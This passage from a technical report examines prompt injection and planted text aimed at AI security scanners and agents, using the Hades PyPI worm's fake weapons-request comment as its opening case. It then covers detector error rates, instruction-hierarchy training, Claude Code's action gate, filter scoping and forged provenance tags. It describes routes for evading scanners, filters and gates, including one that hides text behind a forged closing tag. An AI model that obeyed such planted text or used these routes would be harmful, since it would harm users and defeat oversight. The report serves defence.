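Criminals have tried the crude version of this attack outside the laboratory. On June 8, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of six Python packages for genomics and related research on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, an analysis from the security company Endor Labs, found that they contained a worm that steals passwords and access keys. SC Media reports that Socket, another security company, found 23 malicious package versions in the same Hades wave, and SecurityWeek cites at least 29 packages.

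The worm's main file contains more than five million characters of JavaScript. Lines 1 to 99 are a comment written like a classified briefing. It declares all safety rules suspended and asks for instructions for biological and nuclear weapons. The malicious code is on line 101. JavaScript ignores comments, so the briefing doesn't change what the worm does and can affect only people and programs that read the source code.

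Analysts disagree slightly about the comment's purpose. Socket's researchers thought it was probably there to make an AI tool refuse the analysis. Raj describes it as padding that pollutes the opening of the file, which AI tools often summarise before reading further. Both could be right, since a model won't analyse line 101 if it refuses or if it obeys the comment and starts writing about weapons.

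ESET, also a security company, found a similar trick in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads MATCHBOIL, which the group uses to install more malware. A comment in the script asks for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker and classifies it as a very simple prompt injection. In this report's terms, it is a blocking attack, because the attacker wants the model to refuse the request.

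Other recent malware has tried to defeat AI scanners without triggering a refusal. ESET mentions a planted prompt that instructed any model reading the file to report the package as clean, which is an attempt to take control of the model. Another package repeated a stock phrase of AI assistants tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before the model reached the malicious script.

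### Whether the comments stopped any scanner

There is little public evidence that these comments worked. ESET describes what UAC-0099 was trying to do but reports no scanner that failed because of it. Socket, quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), warns only that the comment can cause refusal or confusion "in weak pipelines", and adds that conventional detection methods still work. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026), an essay on the case, goes further and states that the scanner never reaches the payload, but it doesn't identify a scanner that this happened to.

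Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes one informal test. A user of the social network X gave the file to Anthropic's Fable model and got the notice "Chat paused". The article calls this "by no means scientific" and says that professional scanners probably have better settings. The pause suggests that a filter reacted, not the model itself. So the comment can probably stop someone who pastes a suspicious file into a chat, but the test doesn't show that it can stop a scanner.

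The comparison by Li and colleagues suggests the opposite. An open demand for help with a weapon, the closest match to the Hades comment, blocked GPT-5.2 only 2.0% to 5.6% of the time across the three question sets. However, the models were answering questions from retrieved documents instead of inspecting code, and the experiment had no separate filter. The two results are compatible, because a strong model may ignore the comment while a broad biology filter in front of it flags it. If so, how vulnerable a scanner is depends heavily on which provider's filters it runs behind.

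At least one company, Endor Labs, caught the packages despite the comment and quarantined all six within 30 minutes. Raj notes that the attackers had uploaded them with a JavaScript tool instead of the usual Python ones, a warning sign unrelated to the comment. He doesn't mention whether an AI scanner was involved, so the quick response isn't evidence that AI scanners can resist the comment. The response was also too late to prevent all harm, because stolen data began to arrive in the attackers' account within 20 minutes.

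### Treating a refusal as an alarm

Whether the trick pays off depends less on how often a scanner refuses than on what happens next. Suppose the AI stage of a scanner wrongly clears a piece of malware with probability $b$ when it completes its analysis. A planted comment makes it refuse with probability $r$, and the rest of the system lets a file without a verdict through with probability $a$. The malware then gets through with probability

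$$r\,a + (1-r)\,b.$$

Without the comment, the probability is just $b$. The comment therefore helps the attacker whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, even if refusals are rare, and it backfires whenever $a$ is smaller. With an invented value of 10% for $b$, the malware's chances are:

| How often the comment causes a refusal | If files without a verdict always pass | If further checks always catch them |
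|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 46% | 6% |

This assumes that the comment doesn't affect the scanner's accuracy when it completes a scan. The comment might make the scanner more likely to flag the package, because there is no obvious reason for a genomics package to contain a request for a nuclear weapon.

The formula supports the advice that defenders give. ESET recommends that a lack of output should trigger further checks and that no single language model should have the sole authority to declare code safe. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* turns this into a procedure:

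1. Log the refusal along with the file, the reason and the passage that caused it.
2. Send the file to conventional analysis and to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run safely, without asking another language model first.
3. If either finds something odd, move the file to the front of the queue for human review.

Logging the passage is hard because Anthropic's refusal response doesn't identify it, so the scanner would have to find it by trial and error. The essay also recommends separating comments from code before a model reads either, and labelling the comments as untrusted. That would help with Hades, but Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, points out that an attacker can put the same words in variable names, which a model also reads as text and which are harder to remove.

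Conventional checks have gaps as well. According to Tom's Hardware, the updated malware can wipe itself, commonly when it detects that it is running in a sandbox. Human review also takes time, and ESET warns that attackers could exploit the delay by steering AI agents towards actions that need a person's approval. Someone could flood a review team with harmless files full of talk about weapons. Legitimate files would raise alarms too, including blocklists and the diagnostics company's pathogen table. These demands on reviewers are a good reason to run the automatic checks first and call in a person only when they find something.

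OpenAI and Anthropic both offer programmes that relax cyber safeguards for verified security professionals. As the essay observes, these programmes verify the user but not the author of the file. They also may not stop a filter from flagging the Hades comment, which is about biological and nuclear weapons rather than cybersecurity.

Fallback protects better because a second model can finish the scan, but it also gives the attacker some influence over which model runs it. On Anthropic's platform, a planted biology passage could move a scan from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, and a malware author might well prefer the less capable model.

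Treating refusals as alarms suits scanners because they are built to find bad files. It helps the user with the invoices much less, since that user wants the work done and may have no security team to respond to the alarm. The assistant could set the suspicious file aside and sort the rest, but only if the flag identifies the file that caused it. Otherwise the planted text stops the whole job, as the attacker intended.

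## Detecting injected instructions versus detecting harmful content

A stranger who can write to a folder of invoices could plant an instruction for the assistant to forward every invoice to an outside address. This is a prompt injection. A filter that looks for weapons or malware would not flag it, because forwarding an invoice is ordinary office work.

An injection detector asks whether ingested material is trying to give the model orders. A harmful-content filter asks whether the system is being used to help someone do harm, for example by supplying malware or a recipe for a toxin. The answers can come apart in both directions:

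| Case | Is ingested material trying to give orders? | Is the system helping someone do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A user renames a function in the file with the pathogen table | No | No |
| A user types a request for ransomware, with no files | No | Yes |
| An invoice tells the assistant to list its supplier first | Yes | No |
| A web page tells a coding agent to write ransomware | Yes | Yes |

An injection detector has to scan files and tool results, because injected instructions appear there. It has much less reason to scan the user's typed message, since the user is entitled to give instructions. A harmful-content filter has to assess what the user asks for and what the model supplies, and files provide context for both.

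In the notes case, a harmful-content filter should flag the exchange, but an injection detector should not, because the user has authorised the instructions in the notes.

### Detectors that scan tool results

An injection detector is usually a small classifier that reads each tool result before the model does. When the detector flags a result, the application may drop it, stop the task or add a warning. Detectors are the easiest defence to adopt because developers can add one without changing the model.

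Injected instructions are hard to detect because harmless documents contain instructions too. A recipe and an email asking for a reply by Friday both contain instructions, but these are meant for a human reader. Early detectors often reacted to single words instead of checking who an instruction was for. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) describe a user who asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. A popular detector classified the question as an attack because of the word "ignore".

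To measure the problem, they built a test set called NotInject. They compared word frequencies in attacks and in ordinary prompts, and picked out words that were much more common in attacks. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words. The results were poor for most detectors of the time:

| Filter | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
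|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

InjecGuard is the researchers' own detector. They gave a first version each token in its vocabulary separately and recorded which ones it classified as attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless examples containing those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. For comparison, they also tested Llama Guard 3, a harmful-content filter. It flagged one of the 339 sentences but missed most attacks, even though the researchers had prompted it to look for injections.

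These figures are from 2024, and detectors have improved unevenly since. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that had an F1 score of 0.988 on a conventional test and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. But the detector flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts, drawn from public collections. Four ready-made filters flagged between 15% and 80% of a set of 1,472 such prompts.

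The researchers selected those prompts to provoke false flags, so the rates don't predict what a typical user would see. They better reflect the experience of someone who works on security all day. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem either. None of the three detectors they trained could keep an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of the 872 prompts, and their best average flag rate was about 23%. In one training run, a detector confidently misclassified 32% of the harmless prompts in the larger set, scoring them 0.9 or higher.

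Both test sets consist of prompts, whereas an agent's detector mostly reads records, lists and confirmations. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on text of that kind. AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks for agents, come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a model or an attacker, so every output was harmless by construction. The share of outputs flagged ranged from none to over 90%, depending on the detector:

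| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS (2023) | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs. One output PIGuard flagged was the confirmation "Password updated." PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input Liu tried, so a detector designed to avoid false flags on sentences still raised many on tool results. But the last two rows show that a detector can check every tool result and almost never flag a harmless one.

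With both detectors set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, Horizon-Labs caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, while PIGuard caught 2% and 53%, respectively. Liu attributes the difference to Horizon-Labs having been trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would get more injections past it. The tools were also simulated, and their outputs were cleaner than real web pages.

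Liu also reports results for Sheltron, another detector, which accepts a label for the source of a text. Labelling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false flags from 85.6% to 4.4%. Adding the user's request raised them to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe including the request, and the model may never have been trained on it, so this isn't evidence against using the request in general. It does show that a classifier given the request won't necessarily use it well.

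### Training models to give ingested text no authority

Another approach is to let the model read the planted instruction but train it not to obey. By default, a language model gives all its input roughly equal authority, so an instruction in an invoice can compete with the user's. The instruction hierarchy determines which instruction prevails when two conflict. OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2024, ranking system messages first, then user messages, then tool outputs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new instruction hierarchy could make AI models harder to fool*.

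The ranking has no effect unless the model learns to follow it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) created the training set *IH-Challenge* to teach this, adding a separate level for developers between system and user. During training, the model receives a reward when it follows the right instruction in a conflict between levels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, simple Python scripts check the answers because the language models that judged the 2024 version made too many errors.

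After this training, GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It also reached the maximum score on an internal test of prompt injection against agents, although that test used fixed attacks.

A model could do well on such conflicts by refusing whenever something looks suspicious. OpenAI checked for this with two over-refusal tests, where a higher score is better. Training raised the model's score from 0.79 to 1.00 on one and lowered it from 0.91 to 0.90 on the other. It also lowered the model's score for how much people or graders prefer its answers, from 0.46 to 0.40.

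The hierarchy ranks instructions by authority, not by danger. An instruction to list a supplier first and an instruction to write ransomware both rank lowest if they arrive in a tool result. A user's typed request for ransomware ranks above both, and only a rule from the provider or developer can override it. Training a model to follow the hierarchy therefore can't replace a harmful-content filter. Such training is also of little use when planted text contains no instruction, as with the invented protective order that stopped GPT-5.2 from answering.

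### Claude Code's auto mode

Even a well-trained model will sometimes follow an injected instruction. An action gate adds protection because it can block the resulting action, whatever led the model to attempt it. The best-documented example is in Claude Code, which by default used to prompt the user to approve commands and file changes. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead.

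Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two separate checks. One is a probe that scans tool results, including files and web pages, before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context to distrust the content and return to the user's request. The agent still receives the result, so a false positive need not stop the work.

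The gate checks what the agent does next, in three steps:

1. Actions that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check.
2. For everything else, including shell commands and web requests, a fast classifier answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the fast classifier wants to block, the same model looks again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

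The gate is a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's prose. Anthropic withholds the prose because an agent could argue that a dangerous command is safe or that the user has already approved it. It withholds tool results, where most hostile text enters, so that injections in them can't manipulate the classifier.

Withholding tool results from the gate reduces its accuracy less than one might expect. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to do so. The gate can't read the file, but it can still detect that the agent is about to send passwords to an unknown address and that the user never asked for this. However, it can't check facts that appear only in tool results. If the agent cancels a job with a certain number, the gate can't tell whether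 the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

Anthropic also tested the gate with more and less context. When it could read everything, including files, it did worse on a test of overeager actions, where the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had plainly requested, because it couldn't see the requests.

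The description may be slightly incomplete. According to the blogger finisky's reading of the code in *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, the gate also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file and treats it as part of what the user wants. If that reading is right, someone who can edit the file could influence the gate.

Anthropic published these error rates:

| What Anthropic tested | Number of actions | Error | Fast classifier alone | Both stages |
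|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by its employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts at data theft | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on 253 actions with deliberately vague instructions, found considerably more misses than Anthropic had reported, partly because the gate doesn't check some file edits.

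A false-positive rate of 0.4% per action would still affect about 55% of sessions with 200 gated actions, if the errors were independent. But a false block is much less serious than a filter's flag on the whole context. The gate refuses one action and returns a reason, and the agent usually finds another way. Claude Code involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A file the agent read earlier can't cause repeated blocks, because the gate never reads it.

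Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer figures from a coding study with 1,053 hired testers. Anthropic replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap is large, and their low rejection rate is consistent with the 97% approval rate Anthropic sees among real users.

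Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the gate with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response, reducing the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Much of the improvement came from giving the gate more facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Claude Code selects these facts for a specific decision, whereas an ordinary tool result, such as a file, can contain whatever its author wanted.

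Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, auto mode may have had little to improve, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Results from OpenAI's Codex give a better idea of what a gate can add. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

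Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got a chained attack past auto mode in August 2026 and claims the attack works 80% of the time.

### Would narrower content filters weaken injection defence?

Someone who accepts all this might still want harmful-content filters to flag files based on their content alone. Injection detectors miss attacks, models sometimes follow planted instructions, and gates don't stop everything. A filter that flags dangerous text anywhere in the context will stop some injections that the other defenses miss, and narrowing it would remove that protection.

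How much protection this is depends on what the planted orders ask for:

| Planted order | Would a filter for weapons and malware react to it? | Who receives the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the invoices to an outside address | No | The attacker |
| Delete the project folder | No | Nobody, but the user loses the files |
| Pay a false bill | No | The attacker |
| Explain how to make a toxin | Yes | The user, who didn't ask |
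| Write malware and run it | Yes | The user's own machine |

The first three are the typical aims of prompt injection. Every attack in AgentDojo tries to make the agent take an action, and the attacks by Trajectory Labs aimed at harms such as data theft, financial fraud and phishing. A command that uploads stolen passwords might resemble hacking closely enough to trigger a cyber filter, but an email with an invoice attached or a request to delete a folder wouldn't.

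The toxin order is the clearest case of an injection that a harmful-content filter would catch, but it is an odd attack. The person who planted it doesn't get the answer. The instructions appear on the screen of a user who wanted something else, and the attacker could have asked a model directly. The attack makes more sense if the agent also sends the answer to the attacker or publishes it, and then there is an action for a gate to stop. (If the user planted the order, this is simply the notes case, and the filter should treat it as the user's request.)

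Tests confirm that the overlap is partial. Llama Guard 3 caught 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's test. Shire and Kim ran a smaller version of the filter with its default settings, and it caught 42% of their attacks and flagged 18% of their harmless security-related prompts. The 42% may be too high for instructions hidden in tool results, because their attacks include role-play and other tricks that people type into a chatbot. In Liu's tests, Horizon-Labs caught a much larger share of attacks and flagged a much smaller share of harmless prompts, though the attacks were different.

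A harmful-content filter protects against an injected instruction only when the instruction happens to mention a dangerous subject, and an attacker who wants invoices has no reason to mention one. Even when the filter reacts, blocking the whole request is a poor response, because it stops the user's work and lets attackers block requests on purpose by planting text that triggers the filter. A warning, or removing the injected passage, would deal with the instruction and leave the user's request intact.

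The objection is strongest for the malware row. Suppose a coding agent follows instructions on a web page and adds malicious code to the user's project. Auto mode's gate doesn't check edits inside the project. It would check the code if the agent later tried to run it, but not if the user did. If the probe and the model's training had also failed, a harmful-content filter might be the only automatic check left.

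A filter that checked only the typed message would miss this code, but one that checked the model's output, including the contents of its edits, could catch it without flagging the web page. That would happen only after the model had started to follow the injected instruction, and a provider might reasonably want an earlier warning. The injection probe can give one without treating the page as a request from the user.

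## Recording who wrote each part of the context

Provenance is the record of who or what wrote each part of the context. An injection detector that scans tool results needs it to identify them, and a harmful-content filter needs it to treat a pathogen table in a file differently from a typed question about pathogens. A filter that receives one undivided text has no such record, so it must treat every sentence alike or infer where each one came from.

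In the renaming case, a labelled context might look like this:

| Label | Text |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Follow the project's coding style. |
| User's message | Rename `get_row` to `fetch_row`. |
| Tool result | `get_row` occurs in `assay.py`, lines 12 and 48. |
| File: `assay.py` | The function's code, then a table of strain names and toxin genes |

Without the labels, this is one run of text containing a style rule, an instruction to rename something, two line numbers, some code and a list of genes. A good classifier could often infer from the wording that the user typed the instruction and not the genes, but whoever writes the file controls its wording.

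Labels can also disappear on the way to the filter. Many companies put a gateway, software that relays and checks traffic, between their applications and the model, and the gateway can merge parts of the context that the application kept separate. The gateway from the software company WSO2 can send just one field to Amazon's filter, such as the last message, but if the developer doesn't name a field, it treats everything the application sent as a single string. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a setting in another gateway, AISIX, that joins the user's messages and the current tool results into one text before Microsoft's filter checks them.

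### What developers can already set

Three products let developers choose which parts of a context a filter checks.

- **Amazon Bedrock** is the platform for hosted models run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its filters are called Guardrails. Developers can mark passages for checking, either with a special block, as AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains, or with tags, as in AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. The method depends on which of two interfaces, Converse or InvokeModel, the application uses.
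- **Microsoft Foundry** has separate checks for user prompts, documents and tool responses. Microsoft asks developers to put markers around any document they insert into a prompt.
- **NeMo Guardrails** is a library from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* lists five kinds of check, which it calls rails, including separate ones for user input, retrieved documents and output.

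The table assumes that the developer has attached a filter.

| Product | What it checks by default | What happens to unmarked text | A warning from the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Converse | Text in messages and replies, but not tool results, tool definitions or the arguments of tool calls | The filter reads it until the developer marks something, then generally skips it | Marking one passage stops the checks on unmarked ones |
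| Bedrock, InvokeModel | The whole prompt, but not for prompt attacks | The same | If the tag never changes, a user can close it early and add malicious text |
| Microsoft Foundry | The latest user message and the reply | A document without markers gets no check for hidden instructions | Unescaped documents may not parse correctly |
| NeMo Guardrails | Only what the developer lists | The library sorts text by stage, not by marks, and tool results skip the input checks | Unsafe tool results can influence the reply |

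On Bedrock, whether the input check covers a file can depend on the interface. AWS's built-in harm categories don't include biology, but developers can ban custom topics. Suppose the diagnostics company had banned pathogens. If its coding assistant used Converse and returned the file as a tool result, the input check would skip the table and the renaming would go through. If the assistant copied the file into an untagged InvokeModel prompt, the check would cover the table and could block the renaming. The user's request is the same in both cases and doesn't determine either outcome. With Converse, the input check would also skip the ransomware request in the notes case, leaving only the check on the model's reply.

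AWS's Converse documentation is inconsistent about system prompts. One table lists them among the text that the filter evaluates, but according to a later passage, the filter ignores them unless the developer marks them. Developers can check the trace, a log of how many characters the filter covered (39 of 72 in the sample trace).

Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks is the clearest example of why it matters who wrote each part of the context. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* compares a developer's instruction that begins "You are banking assistant" with a user's attack that begins "You are a chemistry expert". The two look almost the same and differ mainly in who wrote them. InvokeModel therefore runs this filter only if the developer has tagged the user's text.

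Marking is only as reliable as the person or program that does it. A company's central security team can choose a "Selective" setting, which relies on the developers' marks, or override them with "Comprehensive", which checks everything. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* calls "Comprehensive" the safer default for anyone who doesn't want to rely on callers to mark the right text.

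Developers who want to check files and tool results have to add those checks themselves, and the available labels don't fit well. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a newer interface that an application can call at any point, including after a tool returns a result. The interface returns scores, and the application decides how to act on them. Each text needs a role, which "labels the origin of the content" according to AWS's *Concepts*, but the only roles are system, user and assistant. A developer who submits the pathogen table must therefore mislabel it as one of these. The sample code in AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* similarly checks tool results under the policies for model output. However, the developer's own code still keeps track of which tool the text came from. When the filter flags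 a result, the code replaces only that result, and the rest of the task can continue.

By default, Microsoft checks only the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so a passage that caused a flag three turns ago shouldn't cause another when the user types "continue". But if an application inserts a document into that message, the document is part of the latest user content. Microsoft offers checks for hidden instructions in marked documents, but doesn't specify whether marking a document exempts it from the harm check.

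Microsoft warns that an agent's settings completely replace those of the underlying model. In its example, an agent is set to check only user input and output for violence, so Microsoft doesn't scan tool responses for it, however strict the model's own settings are.

Microsoft can also tell the answering model which text came from documents. An option called Spotlighting rewrites documents in Base64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's words. Microsoft leaves it off by default and doesn't offer it for agents. It notes that the encoding makes documents longer and that the model occasionally confuses users by mentioning it. Base64 was also one of the patterns that could set off Anthropic's filters for Sonnet 4.5, so marking documents this way can trigger a filter.

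NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* demonstrates what happens when tool results skip the input checks. A user asks for NVIDIA's stock price on behalf of a client, John Smith, and a tool returns "BOMB ME" as the client's ID. With input checks alone, the assistant repeats the ID in its answer. NVIDIA recommends adding output checks, and the user then gets only "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." NVIDIA presents this as the safe configuration, but it is also a small case of over-refusal, because the text in the ID field keeps the user from getting the stock price.

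### Channel, authorship and endorsement

"Who wrote this?" can mean three things. The channel is how a text arrived, such as through the message box, an upload or a search tool. Authorship is who wrote it. Endorsement is whether the user has adopted it as part of the request. In the notes case, the channel is a file, the author may be a colleague, and the user endorses the text by typing "do what the notes say".

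Software can record which channel a piece of text came through, because the software itself moves the text. It usually can't establish who wrote it. Version-control software, for example, stores a name with every change, but the person making the change can normally set that name. Whether the user endorses the text depends on what the user meant, so a person or a model has to infer it from the conversation.

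Of the three, endorsement matters most for deciding what the user is asking for. If the user tells the model to carry out a ransomware request, it doesn't matter whether a colleague, a stranger or the user wrote it. In the planted-text case, knowing that the user never adopted the alarming passage is enough, even if nobody finds out who put it there. Authorship would help a provider with the separate decision of whether to investigate an account.

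Software can at least record evidence of whether the user endorses a file, such as whether the user attached it, the agent opened it unprompted, or the user approved a plan that cites it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people attach files for many reasons, including to complain about them.

A provider often can't verify even the channel through which text arrived. In its own apps, it can see whether text came through the message box or the upload button. But API customers run their own software and label the text themselves, so a malicious customer could submit a harmful request as a "tool result".

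NVIDIA acknowledges this limit for an experimental version of its library, which checks that every tool result carries the ID of a tool call the model made earlier. The application resends the whole history with each request, so it could have invented both the call and the result. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes the check as "intra-request consistency, not server-verified provenance". The check covers only structure and does not test whether the content is safe.

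A provider that stores the conversation on its own servers could compare the history it receives with its record. If it also runs the search tool, it knows that a given text came from a search, but not who wrote the web page.

### Texts that don't fit one label

The channel, author and endorsement often point to different people. Here are six cases with the labels an ideal record would contain:

| Case | Channel | Author | Has the user endorsed it as a request? |
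|---|---|---|---|
| A user pastes an article into a message | User's message | A journalist | No, unless the user says to follow it |
| A user writes a request into a file | File | The user | Yes, once the user says to follow it |
| Text in a file imitates a user's message | File | An attacker | No |
| The assistant's summary of a file stays in the conversation | Model's earlier reply | The model, drawing on the file | No |
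| Memory returns a note from an earlier session | Memory | Often the model, drawing on what it read then | Only if the user adopted it, then or now |
| One agent writes another agent's instructions | Message from an agent | The first agent | Only where it matches what the user asked for |

When a user pastes an article, the software correctly records that the text arrived in the user's message, so a filter that relies on this label will treat the journalist's words as the user's. An application could detect that the text was pasted, but people paste their own drafts too. Microsoft's document markers would solve the problem if they were placed correctly, which requires finding where the user's words stop and the article begins. A model can often infer this from a phrase like "here's the article", but it may be wrong, and a user could exploit the inference by presenting their own request as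 a quotation.

When a user writes a request in a file, the channel label correctly shows that the text came from a file, but it makes the user's own words look like someone else's. Software can find the user's instruction to follow the file, but has to interpret it, because "use the notes" could mean to follow the instructions in the notes or to cite them.

Forged labels are more of an engineering problem. Suppose an application marks the user's text with a tag, and a file contains a copy of that tag. The right label is still "file", and software can know this as long as it doesn't read labels out of the text itself. Converse keeps each piece of text in its own field, so a tag inside a file is just more text. InvokeModel puts tags and text in the same string, so AWS recommends ending each tag with a random suffix that changes with every request. A suffix can have up to 20 letters and digits.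 If capitals count as different letters, the number of possible suffixes of the full length is

$$62^{20} \approx 7 \times 10^{35},$$

whereas a suffix of three characters, as in AWS's examples, allows only about 238,000.

On Bedrock, tags mark the text that the filter should check. A user who adds a forged closing tag can hide the rest of a message from the filter. A stranger who plants an opening tag in a file could make the filter check the file's text and flag it, which is a blocking attack. Microsoft uses the same document markers for everyone and tells developers to JSON-escape documents so that its safety system can parse them. Escaping changes the quotation marks that form part of the marker, so it may also make a forged marker inside a document harder to pass off as real, though Microsoft doesn't give that as the reason.

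A correct record of who wrote each part doesn't protect a model that reads everything as one sequence and accepts any claim in the text about who wrote it. Attackers put fake conversation turns in user prompts and documents to confuse models, and Microsoft's detectors check for them in both places. Fake turns could also confuse a filter built on a language model.

### Carrying labels through an agent's steps

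The remaining three cases are harder because the model writes new text from old text, and an ordinary conversation log doesn't record which old text it used. If the assistant summarises the report with the nerve-agent chapter, the summary enters the history as one of the model's own replies. That label is accurate, but it doesn't show that the content came from a file. A coding tool that condenses a long session loses more information about sources, because it can combine the user's request and the contents of a stranger's file in one paragraph.

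Agent security researchers have begun to address this with information-flow control, which labels data and tracks those labels as a program combines the data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from relying only on prompts and output filters to tracking where information comes from and what it may influence. Its examples include StruQ (2025), which separates instructions from untrusted data through structured channels, and CaMeL (2026), which restricts how outside data can affect an agent's behaviour.

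*SPA* (2026) has a simple rule for summaries. In this system, a quarantined model, one that can't use tools, processes untrusted text. Its output $x$ gets the label

$$\lambda(x) = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n).$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the texts the model received for that step, and $\lambda$ gives the label of each. The symbol $\sqcup$ combines labels by keeping the strictest secrecy and the lowest trust among them. The term $pc$ is the label of the circumstances in which the step runs. If the agent writes a summary only because an untrusted email asked for one, $pc$ is untrusted too. A summary made from a trusted request and an untrusted file is therefore untrusted, and an attacker can't remove the untrusted label by having the model rephrase the text.

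The rule works because each step has a short list of inputs. But an ordinary agent rereads its whole context on every call, so everything it writes after opening a file would inherit the file's label. Such labels are never too lenient, but they soon become useless for telling one piece of text from another.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) instead estimates whether a particular text contributed to the output. It calls the influence explicit if pieces of the source reappear, even in altered form, and implicit if the source affects the agent's decision without appearing in the result. If a planted note leads the assistant to leave one invoice out of the sorted list, the influence is implicit because the list contains none of the note's words. A log can't show this kind of influence with certainty, so each label includes a confidence score between 0 and 1. These labels are more selective than SPA's,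 but they can be wrong.

*Ghost in the Agent* treats memory, like web searches and emails, as a source that may contain an attacker's text. This is a sensible precaution because a saved note may paraphrase a hostile web page, but it also applies to notes that record what the user really said, such as "I prefer short function names". A better label for a note is the one its text had when the model saved it. Software has to store that label with the note, because no later step can reliably recover it.

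When the main agent delegates a task, the system needs a record of whose wishes the instructions carry out, because the agent may have copied the user's request, reworded it, or added something it read on a web page. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) keeps a graph that links every argument of a tool call to the user's prompt or to the earlier calls that supplied it, and it treats an unknown source as hostile. It also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row a value has passed through, and treats two or more as the signature of a laundered injection. Legitimate research can also match this pattern, for instance when an agent finds a link in a search result, opens the page and copies an address from it.

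These systems are designed mainly to control what agents do with data, not to help a content filter decide what a user wants. Their labels show how far to trust a text, but a user can still endorse a text with a low-trust label. In the notes case, the notes are still labeled untrusted because of their origin, even after the user has told the model to follow them.

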